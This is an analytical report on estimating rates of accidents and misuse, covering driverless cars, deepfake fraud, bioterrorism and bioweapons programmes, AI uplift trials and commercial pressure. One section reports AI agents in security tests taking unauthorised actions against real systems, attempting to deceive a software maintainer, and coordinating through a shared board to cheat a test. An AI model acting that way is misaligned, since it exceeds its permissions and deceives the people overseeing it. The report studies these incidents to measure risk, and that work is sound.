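The driving has to be similar as well, or a taxi that spends its day in a crowded city centre would look worse than a commuter on a quiet suburban street. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article covering 56.7 million miles, matched the human figures by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's current figures exclude motorways and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

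No other company in the institute's study can be compared under these requirements. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but neither published its driverless mileage, so nobody can tell which was more dangerous.

Even a fair crash rate leaves out harms that don't involve a crash. The AI Incident Database has reports of a Waymo car blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and of other Waymo cars driving into closed construction zones.

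### Fraud, fake images and other misuse

Ordinary use is a poor denominator for measuring misuse. If honest use of AI triples while fraudsters cheat twice as many people, harm per use falls by a third. A chatbot maker might fairly regard that as progress, but a police force would not, because twice as many people have lost money.

Scams, political influence campaigns and fake sexual images made up 43% of the database's entries for May to July 2026, and 45% of the 109 entries in Atherton's previous *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covers February to April. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, faster than any other kind. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

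In a typical scam, criminals make a video of a familiar person recommending an investment or a medicine. One Canadian pensioner reportedly lost nearly $1 million after seeing a fake video of Prime Minister Mark Carney. In the Balkans, scammers used the faces of well-known local doctors to sell creams and blood-pressure remedies. Influence campaigns can be less conspicuous. In Bulgaria, a network of apparently fake Facebook profiles with AI-generated portraits boosted one party's posts before an election.

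The number of entries in the database is a very poor measure of the volume of misuse. In early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were creating sexualised images of real women and children. By one estimate that Booth cites, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. That daily figure is more than 400 times the number of incidents the database recorded in all of 2025.

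The record also often doesn't show which technology was responsible. In more than a third of the incidents since 2023, the AI developer is unknown. A victim may know that a scam video appeared on Facebook, but rarely knows which program made it.

Cybercrime has to be distinguished from accidents, because AI systems can damage computers without a criminal being involved. Atherton's spring roundup separates an accident, in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's main database while working on something else, from a case of misuse, in which somebody used a chatbot to help steal Mexican government data. An accident rate for coding assistants could divide accidents by the number of tasks, but dividing thefts by tasks would mostly reflect how many law-abiding programmers had started using the assistants.

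A better denominator for fraud or cybercrime would be the number of people or organisations attacked. Mengesha and colleagues could not find usable figures for this, because attackers don't declare their attempts and victims seldom report the failed ones. They left cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassified. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using a denominator much larger than the number of people targeted.

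As a proxy for deepfake use, Abraham and colleagues counted how many programmers had starred, or bookmarked, eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every two years. This measures interest among programmers, but it misses people who use commercial apps and doesn't distinguish fraudsters from legitimate users such as film students.

Weak figures can still spread widely. Abraham and colleagues describe how one of the database's blog posts called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale. The claim may be true, but it was based on an editor's reading of news reports.

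Surveys would be more useful here, as they are for stimulant misuse. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults whether anyone had tried to cheat them with a fake voice or video, and whether the attempt had worked, although many would not know that the voice was fake.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during security tests. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Nobody intended these attacks, so they were accidents by the definition used here, even though they would have been crimes if a person had carried them out.

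The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found such behaviour in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

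Ten out of 122 is 8%, with an interval of about 4% to 15%. The interval is too narrow because the runs were not independent, as some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. The rate also varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, in 35 runs. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so these rates do not apply to the public versions.

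In October AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The institute's *Incident Report* had already attributed part of the behaviour to faulty instructions, which in some runs made the task seem impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. But agents also took unauthorised actions in runs where they had the necessary instructions, so better instructions might have lowered the rate, though probably not to zero.

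The rate from Anthropic's figures is thousands of times lower. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July the company reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. That is about 2 per 100,000 runs, with an interval from 0.4 to 6. The two rates measure different things, since Anthropic counted break-ins and the institute counted any unauthorised action against outsiders. The tests also differed in difficulty and in the models used.

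At OpenAI the problem is deciding what to count. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three investigators spent six days at the company's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used a shared message board to help each other cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An assessor could count this as one incident, 700 or 1,200. To calculate a rate per agent, they would also need to know how many agents OpenAI had run under similar conditions.

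### What late discovery does to the record

Anthropic's count soon rose from three to four. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a batch of test records that its first search had missed. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, SecurityWeek reports. The first search had therefore got both the number of events and the denominator wrong, and the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

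The UK institute was quicker, raising the alarm within about three days of the first unauthorised action. It had not set up real-time monitoring of the agents, and noticed only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. It is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

Late discovery distorts the timing of incidents as well as their number. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, combines break-ins at three organisations between April and July into one record dated 1 September. A monthly plot of such records would show a single event in September and none in the spring.

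It would be equally risky to conclude from the public record that agents began to misbehave in 2026. Newer models are more capable and may well attack real systems more often, but developers also started searching seriously only after the first cases came to light. There may be fewer known cases from 2025 because fewer occurred or because developers had not looked closely.

Developers are in a better position to settle this than pathogen laboratories are. Nobody can now count the flasks that technicians dropped in 2015, but AI companies often keep a full written record of what their agents did. They could search old and new records in the same way, which would keep the share of incidents recorded roughly constant and give them the number of runs to use as a denominator. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside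 investigators to be able to do this kind of search on the data from a model's training, to find out how often similar incidents happened there.

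## Estimating deliberate misuse meant to kill many people

The Poisson model assumes that events are independent and happen at a steady rate. That is a fair approximation for accidents such as flasks falling off a laboratory bench, but a poor one for attacks, because attackers choose their targets, learn from failures and respond to defences. A rail along the bench means fewer flasks fall, but a thief who finds the laboratory's freezer locked might steal the key, try another laboratory or give up.

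In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of terrorists using any of 28 biological agents. It asked experts how likely attackers were to choose each course of action. A National Research Council committee objected that this treated terrorists' decisions as random, like natural disasters. The committee wanted analysts to work out these decisions from what attackers want and what they can see of American defences. It also objected to the department's estimate of repeated attacks, because every figure in the model would change after the first attack. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

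### A chain from access to harm

An analyst can still break the problem into links and multiply them. The expected number of deaths per year is

people with access × share who wish to kill many × share of those who try in a year × share who succeed × deaths per success

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) examined whether lone actors, groups or governments pose the greatest biological threat. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of steps, and more powerful attackers are more likely to complete each one but are much rarer. The numbers in this table are invented.

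| | Lone actors | Groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with access | 10 million | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share who wish to kill many | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Share of those who try in a year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
| Attempts a year | 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Chance of passing each step | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Successes a year, with four steps | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | 0.0205 |
| Successes a year, with two steps | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.032 |

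When an attack takes four steps, states cause about 90% of the successes, even though they make one attempt for every hundred by lone actors. When it takes two steps, lone actors cause half of the successes. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern. A successful attack is most likely to come from a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

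If a new technology gives ten times as many individuals access and changes nothing else, lone actors succeed ten times as often. With four steps, the total number of successes rises by only 20%, because most of them come from states. With two steps, it rises more than fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.55 a year.

The newcomers would probably be less skilled, though. If they had a 5% chance of passing each of the four steps instead of 10%, the number of successes by lone actors would rise by a little over half instead of tenfold.

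Sandberg and Nelson also found that the hardest step matters most. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of passing each of three steps but only a 0.1% chance of passing the fourth. Making the three easy steps certain would multiply the overall chance of success by about 1.37, while raising the chance of passing the fourth to 1% would multiply it by ten.

The number of deaths per successful attack is very uncertain. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates that a biological or chemical attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Because the likelihood falls so slowly as attacks get larger, the average depends almost entirely on the largest attack the analyst considers possible. Among attacks that kill anyone, the average is about 200 deaths if no attack can kill more than 10,000 people, and about 2,000 if the limit is a million. Past attacks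 were too small to show where the limit is.

### Attacks by groups and individuals

In 1984 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella. Manheim and Lewis report 751 infections, 45 hospitalizations and no deaths. The group wanted to keep voters at home during a local election, not to kill them. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene, and the deliberate contamination became known about a year later.

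The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people. It attacked Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s, but both attempts failed. In 1995 it released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the city's underground and killed 14 people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that a better method of release could have killed hundreds. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that the cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction.

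In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, but he died before he could stand trial.

Seth Carus, a scholar at the US National Defense University, catalogued illicit uses of biological agents since 1900. Many cases were ordinary crimes or empty threats. In 1996, for example, a hospital laboratory worker in Dallas gave colleagues pastries laced with bacteria, and 12 of them fell ill.

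The number of biological attacks depends heavily on the definition. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism after COVID-19, uses a database of attacks and plots that listed 107 bioterrorist incidents in 2017. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Manheim and Lewis count only one successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, the 2001 anthrax letters.

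If we count those letters together with Aum's two failures, one attempt in three succeeded. That rate is probably much too high, because an attacker who gives up after months of failed work at home leaves no victims, and nobody may ever learn of the attempt.

### State weapons programmes

States have killed far more people with biological weapons than terrorists have. The Japanese army spread plague, cholera and other diseases during its war in China in the 1930s and 1940s. Some estimates of the death toll reach the hundreds of thousands, but nobody has a reliable count.

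The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans even the development of such weapons, so a government that breaks it has strong reason to hide both attacks and accidents. Manheim and Lewis list deliberate releases by Rhodesia and South Africa in the late 1970s, and tests on humans by Iraq and North Korea. They put the Rhodesian toll at thousands infected and at least 82 dead, but historians dispute whether the anthrax outbreak there was deliberate. The South African toll is unclear.

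### Why so many attempts failed

The American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African bioweapons programmes, and Aum's, all produced little of military value. By Righetti's figures, the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion and the United States $700 million. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames a shortage of practical know-how. Her book on these programmes, which Eukaryote Writes Blog summarises, argues that much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which exists only in people's heads and hands. Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to share and forces leaders to trust what their managers tell them.

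Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, think people rely too much on this obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that a beginner can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. Their evidence includes the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year, but those students have teachers and don't have to hide. The state programmes are also an imperfect guide, because an army wants large quantities of a dependable weapon, while a terrorist might settle for much less.

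Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) that an attacker's hardest step by far would be learning how a newly designed organism will spread in the real world. He argues that nobody can calculate this, and that finding out requires slow, expensive testing that only a large programme could afford. A reckless attacker could skip the tests, but Montague expects an untested organism to fail. His argument is much weaker for diseases that already spread between people, although he points out that doctors would at least recognise those.

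It's also possible that hardly anyone with the skills wants to use them this way. Transformer notes that the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year, yet attacks are extremely rare. Righetti assumes that about 150,000 people have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and that each year about 0.3 per million of them would try to make a virus for an attack. That works out to about one attempt every 22 years, so two decades without one would not be surprising.

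This disagreement matters for forecasting. If few people want to kill on this scale, spreading the skills may add few attacks. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead holds that enough people would be willing but have lacked the technology. We can't settle this from the record, because an attack requires both the wish and the skill, and we mostly see only whether an attack happened.

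Insiders who already had the skills and access to a laboratory carried out some of the successful attacks, including the Dallas pastry poisoning and, if the FBI was right, the anthrax letters. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin warned in CTC Sentinel (2022) that the most significant new risks come largely from knowledgeable insiders, groups backed by hostile states, and irresponsible experimenters.

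### Accidents in weapons programmes

In April 1979, staff at a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores drifted over part of the city. Estimates of the death toll range from just over 60 to more than 100. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The Soviet Union had joined the treaty that banned such weapons, so its programme was misuse, although the release was an accident. An assessor could list the event under both headings but should count the deaths only once.

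Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about catastrophic risks, thinks accidents could be the greater danger in future programmes too. In *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release* (2020), he applied the American rate of about one infection per 100 working years in high-containment laboratories to the Soviet programme. At that rate, 10,000 scientists working for 20 years would have had about 2,000 infections. If all 50,000 staff faced the same risk, there would have been about 10,000.

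A survey that Shulman cites found that 4.2% of known laboratory infections were fatal. At that rate, 84 to 420 people would have died in the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, thought that dozens of staff had died, perhaps more than 100. His estimate fits the lower end of that range, although Shulman warns that Alibek's memoir may not be reliable.

The American rate may not apply to the Soviet staff. It is based on only three infections, so the Soviet projection could be anywhere from about 400 infections to 28,000. The projection also assumes that the staff spent all their working hours with pathogens, which can't be true of guards and clerks. On the other hand, Soviet safety standards may have been worse, and the staff were producing weapons by the tonne.

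At the much lower American rate per person with access to select agents, there would have been only 11 to 57 Soviet infections. Alibek describes 20 scientists infected with a single disease, glanders, as well as the dozens of deaths. If he is even roughly right, that rate is far too low for the Soviet programme. His account supports a high accident rate but doesn't show that Shulman's figure is correct.

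According to Shulman, the Soviet programme's many accidents did not start a pandemic because nearly all its agents, including anthrax, spread poorly or not at all between people. Smallpox was the main exception, and there was a vaccine for it. If a future programme had the same accidents with an agent that spread easily and had no vaccine, the results could be much worse.

A state with such a programme would also have little reason to use its weapon, because it would kill the state's own people. Shulman uses the record of nuclear weapons to set an upper bound on how often a state would use such a weapon. Nuclear-armed states have gone roughly 500 country-years since 1945 without using nuclear weapons in war, so by the rule of three the yearly chance per state is at most about 0.6%. He thinks accidental releases are at least ten times as likely as deliberate use.

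Most of the Soviet releases he lists involved agents that don't spread between people. The clear exception was an open-air smallpox test near the Aral Sea in 1971, which infected ten people and killed three. One contagious release in 20 years is a rate of 5% a year, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 28%, which overlaps with the limit for deliberate use.

Between 1963 and 1978, smallpox escaped three times from two accredited British laboratories, causing at least 80 cases and three deaths. Calculating an escape rate would require counting the smallpox laboratories with no escapes too. Still, these escapes show that contagious agents do get out of laboratories that are trying to contain them. Shulman's conclusion is therefore probably right for a government that wants its country to survive, but it doesn't apply to a group like Aum, which might want a catastrophe.

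### Whether AI helps novices

*How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that a December 2024 review found no immediate biological risk from the AI models of the time. Researchers have since tested whether AI helps real people, and the results differ between computer work and laboratory work.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some had AI models and the internet, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information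 despite the models' safeguards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the larger and more realistic test (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks and without human guidance, participants attempted tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

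With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

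The result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that hands-on skill is the main obstacle, because bad advice from the AI was also part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 finished the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that only 29 had used the right materials and method, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to as much as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes.

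The 29 may have been more careful or able than the rest, so correct advice might not have helped the others as much. The trial is also a poor guide to current AI, because it tested models now well over a year old. Newer systems can do more of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading AI agents matched or beat experts at tasks combining biology and software. In one test, an AI wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully, so some tasks may no longer need a person with laboratory skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory project OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can complete alone.

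The known cases of worrying use involve experts, not novices. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons. Some used false accounts or intermediaries to get around the company's access rules. One group took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards after Claude refused to help.

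Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, cautioned that none of this shows a link to a weapons programme, since the same research can serve medicine or defence. The five cases also can't provide a rate, because Anthropic selected them as notable examples. Novices may be underrepresented, since their clumsy questions may be easier to block and less interesting to write about.

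### What this does to a rate from the past

Righetti estimates that there is currently a 0.15% chance each year that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, will start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning an attack, he estimates that the chance would rise to about 1% a year without new safeguards.

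| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance, median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to attack than biologists with doctorates. He also assumes that the share of science graduates who attempt an attack would double once success looked more realistic. Multiplying the old number of attacks by the improvement in skill would miss this increase in attempts.

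We can't confirm even the lower estimate from history. Fifty years without such an epidemic would be compatible with a yearly chance of up to 6%, which is 40 times Righetti's starting figure.

The laboratory trial partly tests his scenario. AI from mid-2025 did not noticeably increase the share of novices who completed the core tasks, let alone raise it by 10 percentage points. The trial's statistical model estimated a 1.4-fold benefit for a single task but only about a 1.3-fold benefit for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.4. Multiplying the single-task benefit across three tasks would give 2.7-fold, well above the model's estimate. Repeating the trial with current models would be a much better basis for updating the risk estimate than counting attacks for another decade.

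## Testing whether commercial and personal pressure causes accidents and misuse

Many accidents and misuses involved money, ambition or haste, but these cases alone can't show that pressure caused them, because investigators rarely check for the same pressures in projects that went well.

Suppose ten out of 1,000 engineering projects end in a serious accident, and inquiries find that eight of the ten were behind schedule. If 800 of the 1,000 projects were behind schedule, the accident rate was 1% for late projects (8 / 800) and also 1% for the rest (2 / 200). If only 400 were behind schedule, the rates were 2% (8 / 400) and 0.33% (2 / 600), so late projects were six times as likely to end in a serious accident. The ten inquiry reports would be identical in both cases.

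Hindsight also biases accident investigations. An investigator who knows that somebody died will look for cost-cutting and missed warnings, and will usually find them, because most organisations have some of both.

### Three cases

A detailed case can still show how pressure might have led to harm. James Wilson, who directed the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, had founded Genovo, a company that helped fund his institute and stood to profit from its research. Federal investigators alleged that the team had treated Gelsinger even though a blood test result was outside the trial's limits, and had continued the trial after earlier patients showed signs of liver damage. The university and the researchers later settled without admitting wrongdoing. Wilson's shares gave him a reason to continue, but so did his confidence in the treatment. We can't tell whether a team with no financial stake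 would have decided differently.

The evidence about motive is stronger in He Jiankui's case. A Shenzhen court found that he and his colleagues had broken the rules in pursuit of fame and profit, and he had hired an American publicist before the news of the edited babies came out. But many other ambitious scientists knew how to edit embryos and did not use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

In the third case, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software was driving while the human operator behind the wheel watched a television show on her phone. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but FreightWaves'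 *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* reports that the board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture".

Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. One driver costs less than two, so commercial pressure is a plausible reason for the cut. However, the board's findings describe how badly Uber managed safety but do not give the reason. Uber could have measured the effect of the cut by comparing near misses per mile before and after.

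### Companies that are short of money

Studies of many companies can include those where nothing went wrong. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each airline's accidents per flight with its operating profit margin the year before, adjusting for differences such as flight length and experience. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), airlines had 7.4% fewer accidents, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95% interval runs from about 14% fewer accidents to 1% more, so this result alone could be due to chance.

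Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce the same pattern even if money had no effect on safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with itself in other years and found a stronger link between profit and safety. In that comparison, the same rise in margin was associated with about 19% fewer accidents at small airlines, but large airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely.

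*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) compared debt and worker injuries at 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was higher by about 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the following year. Injuries weren't linked to the company's later debt, which is some evidence that they weren't causing the debt.

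Indebted companies might still differ from others in ways that the data don't show. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut encouraged companies to bring home their foreign profits.
- In the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies whose loans were due had trouble replacing them.
- Changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

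All three tests linked higher cash flow to lower injury rates. By their estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce a company's injury rate by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test included only 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that any one of the results could have another explanation, but it is harder to find one that fits all three.

### Companies chasing a target

Some companies cut corners when they have enough money but are close to missing a target. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) studied American companies whose profits met or barely beat financial analysts' forecasts. Their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), reports an injury rate about 12% higher at these companies than at others. *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F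 Expert Engineers, 2017) gives a range of 5% to 15% and reports a sample of 868 companies, with 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces.

Injuries were more common where these companies had cut spending that can include training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. The link was weaker in industries with strong unions and in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation.

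A company that misses its forecast by a cent is under about as much pressure as one that beats it by a cent. The study is therefore better evidence about what companies did to reach the target than about the pressure itself. Even if those actions caused all the extra injuries, they would account for only about 12 in every 112 injuries, or 11%, at companies that just reached it.

Attention from investors may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and suggests that the analysts act as outside monitors.

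High demand can also be dangerous, because a mine loses more money by stopping work for a safety check when metal prices are high. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines. Injuries and breaches fell when events gave the mines more cash without making their output more valuable, so a shortage of cash can be dangerous too.

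The airline evidence isn't entirely consistent either. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to BYU, that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below a target based on their recent performance. Each 10% gap from that target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This agrees with Caskey and Ozel's finding that companies are most dangerous near a target, but it is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that airlines tended to have more accidents after unprofitable years.

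### Nuclear plants sold to private owners

Starting in the late 1990s, American electricity companies sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers. The old owners had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell power at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to spend less on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold and those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. Hausman's 2014 article for the London School of Economics reports falls in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Earlier research had found that the sold plants' electricity generation also rose, by 10 percentage points.

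Hausman's explanation is that safety problems lead to shutdowns, and a private owner loses a lot of money whenever a reactor shuts down. The old owners had less to lose, because their prices covered their costs. This incentive depends on a regulator willing to close an unsafe plant. It may also fail at a plant about to close for good, since the owner has little future income to protect.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. The improvement is therefore in doubt, but neither analysis supports the critics' prediction that safety would get noticeably worse.

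None of these measures captures the risk of a meltdown, which is what most people fear. Ordinary injury rates can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and federal investigators partly blamed cost-cutting. A later inquiry found that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of everyday injuries as evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions.

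### Why Canada's private laboratories look safest

In Canada, private companies report far fewer laboratory accidents than universities and government laboratories do, according to Tran and colleagues. If profit made laboratories careless, we would expect companies to have more accidents.

| Sector, 2024 | Licences | Exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences | 95% interval | People affected |
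|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private industry | 523 | 6 | 11.5 | 4 to 25 | 24 |
| Academic | 221 | 24 | 108.6 | 70 to 162 | 19 |
| Hospital | 166 | 26 | 156.6 | 102 to 230 | 63 |
| Public health | 42 | 11 | 261.9 | 131 to 469 | 22 |

Chance can't explain differences this large, and the private rate also averaged 11.5 from 2016 to 2023. Private laboratories may work more safely. They may also do less hands-on work under each licence, or handle organisms they have already identified, whereas a public health laboratory opens cultures from patients with unknown infections. Companies may also report a smaller share of their incidents.

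The last column gives a slight reason to suspect under-reporting. Private industry had about 46 affected people per 1,000 licences and academic laboratories had 86, a less than twofold gap, compared with a more than ninefold gap in incidents. The average private incident affected four people. Tran and colleagues suggest that more people may have been working on the task or standing nearby, but the pattern would look the same if companies reported only the incidents that were too big to ignore. With only six private incidents, though, a single large one could account for most of the 24 people affected. The academic figures are also odd, because they show fewer affected people than incidents.

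Infections are harder to hide than spills, and private industry had none of the three confirmed or suspected infections in 2024. But this doesn't help much, because at the national ratio of three infections to 71 incidents, private industry's six incidents would produce only 0.25 infections on average.

The type of owner is also a poor measure of pressure. A hospital laboratory makes no profit, but it may be short of staff and have a doctor waiting for the result. A better test would compare incidents per hour of hands-on work between busy and quiet months in the same laboratories.

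### Haste, career, self-improvement and grievance

Haste is hard to identify in accident records. "Human factors" contributed to 44 of Canada's 71 incidents (62%), but this category includes both slips, such as dropping a tube, and deliberate violations, such as skipping the safety cabinet to save time. Skipping the cabinet is also misuse under the definitions used here. If incident forms had separate boxes for slips and violations, researchers could see whether corner-cutting increases when laboratories are busy.

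Some incidents involved neither, because staff didn't know that a culture contained a dangerous organism. Telling them to slow down would not have helped.

Career pressure can distort how researchers report their work as well as how they do it. The Shanghai researchers who left a child's death out of their *Nature* paper had an obvious interest in publishing a favorable result. But every research team whose patient dies has the same interest, and many report the death, so that interest alone doesn't explain the omission.

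We can test whether people under more pressure use enhancement drugs more. It makes little sense to ask whether the wish for self-improvement causes enhancement, because that wish is part of the definition. In the survey of German-speaking surgeons by Franke and colleagues, those who felt more pressure to perform were more likely to have used drugs to improve their thinking or mood. But the surgeons answered only once, so we can't tell whether the pressure led to the drug use. Ambitious people may both feel more pressure and be more willing to take drugs, and people who have taken them may remember being under pressure as a way to justify it.

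Grievance matters mostly for deliberate harm. The FBI believed that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters partly because he feared the government would abandon the vaccine programme he had spent years on. The cults that attacked Oregon and Tokyo were not trying to make money, and neither were the state weapons programmes. Reducing commercial pressure would probably do little to prevent this kind of misuse.

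### Harm that costs the company nothing

Hausman's explanation for safer reactors works only if the owner pays for safety failures. Financial filings give some idea of which AI harms companies expect to pay for, because companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents from 2016 to 2026 that involved registered companies' systems.

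| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
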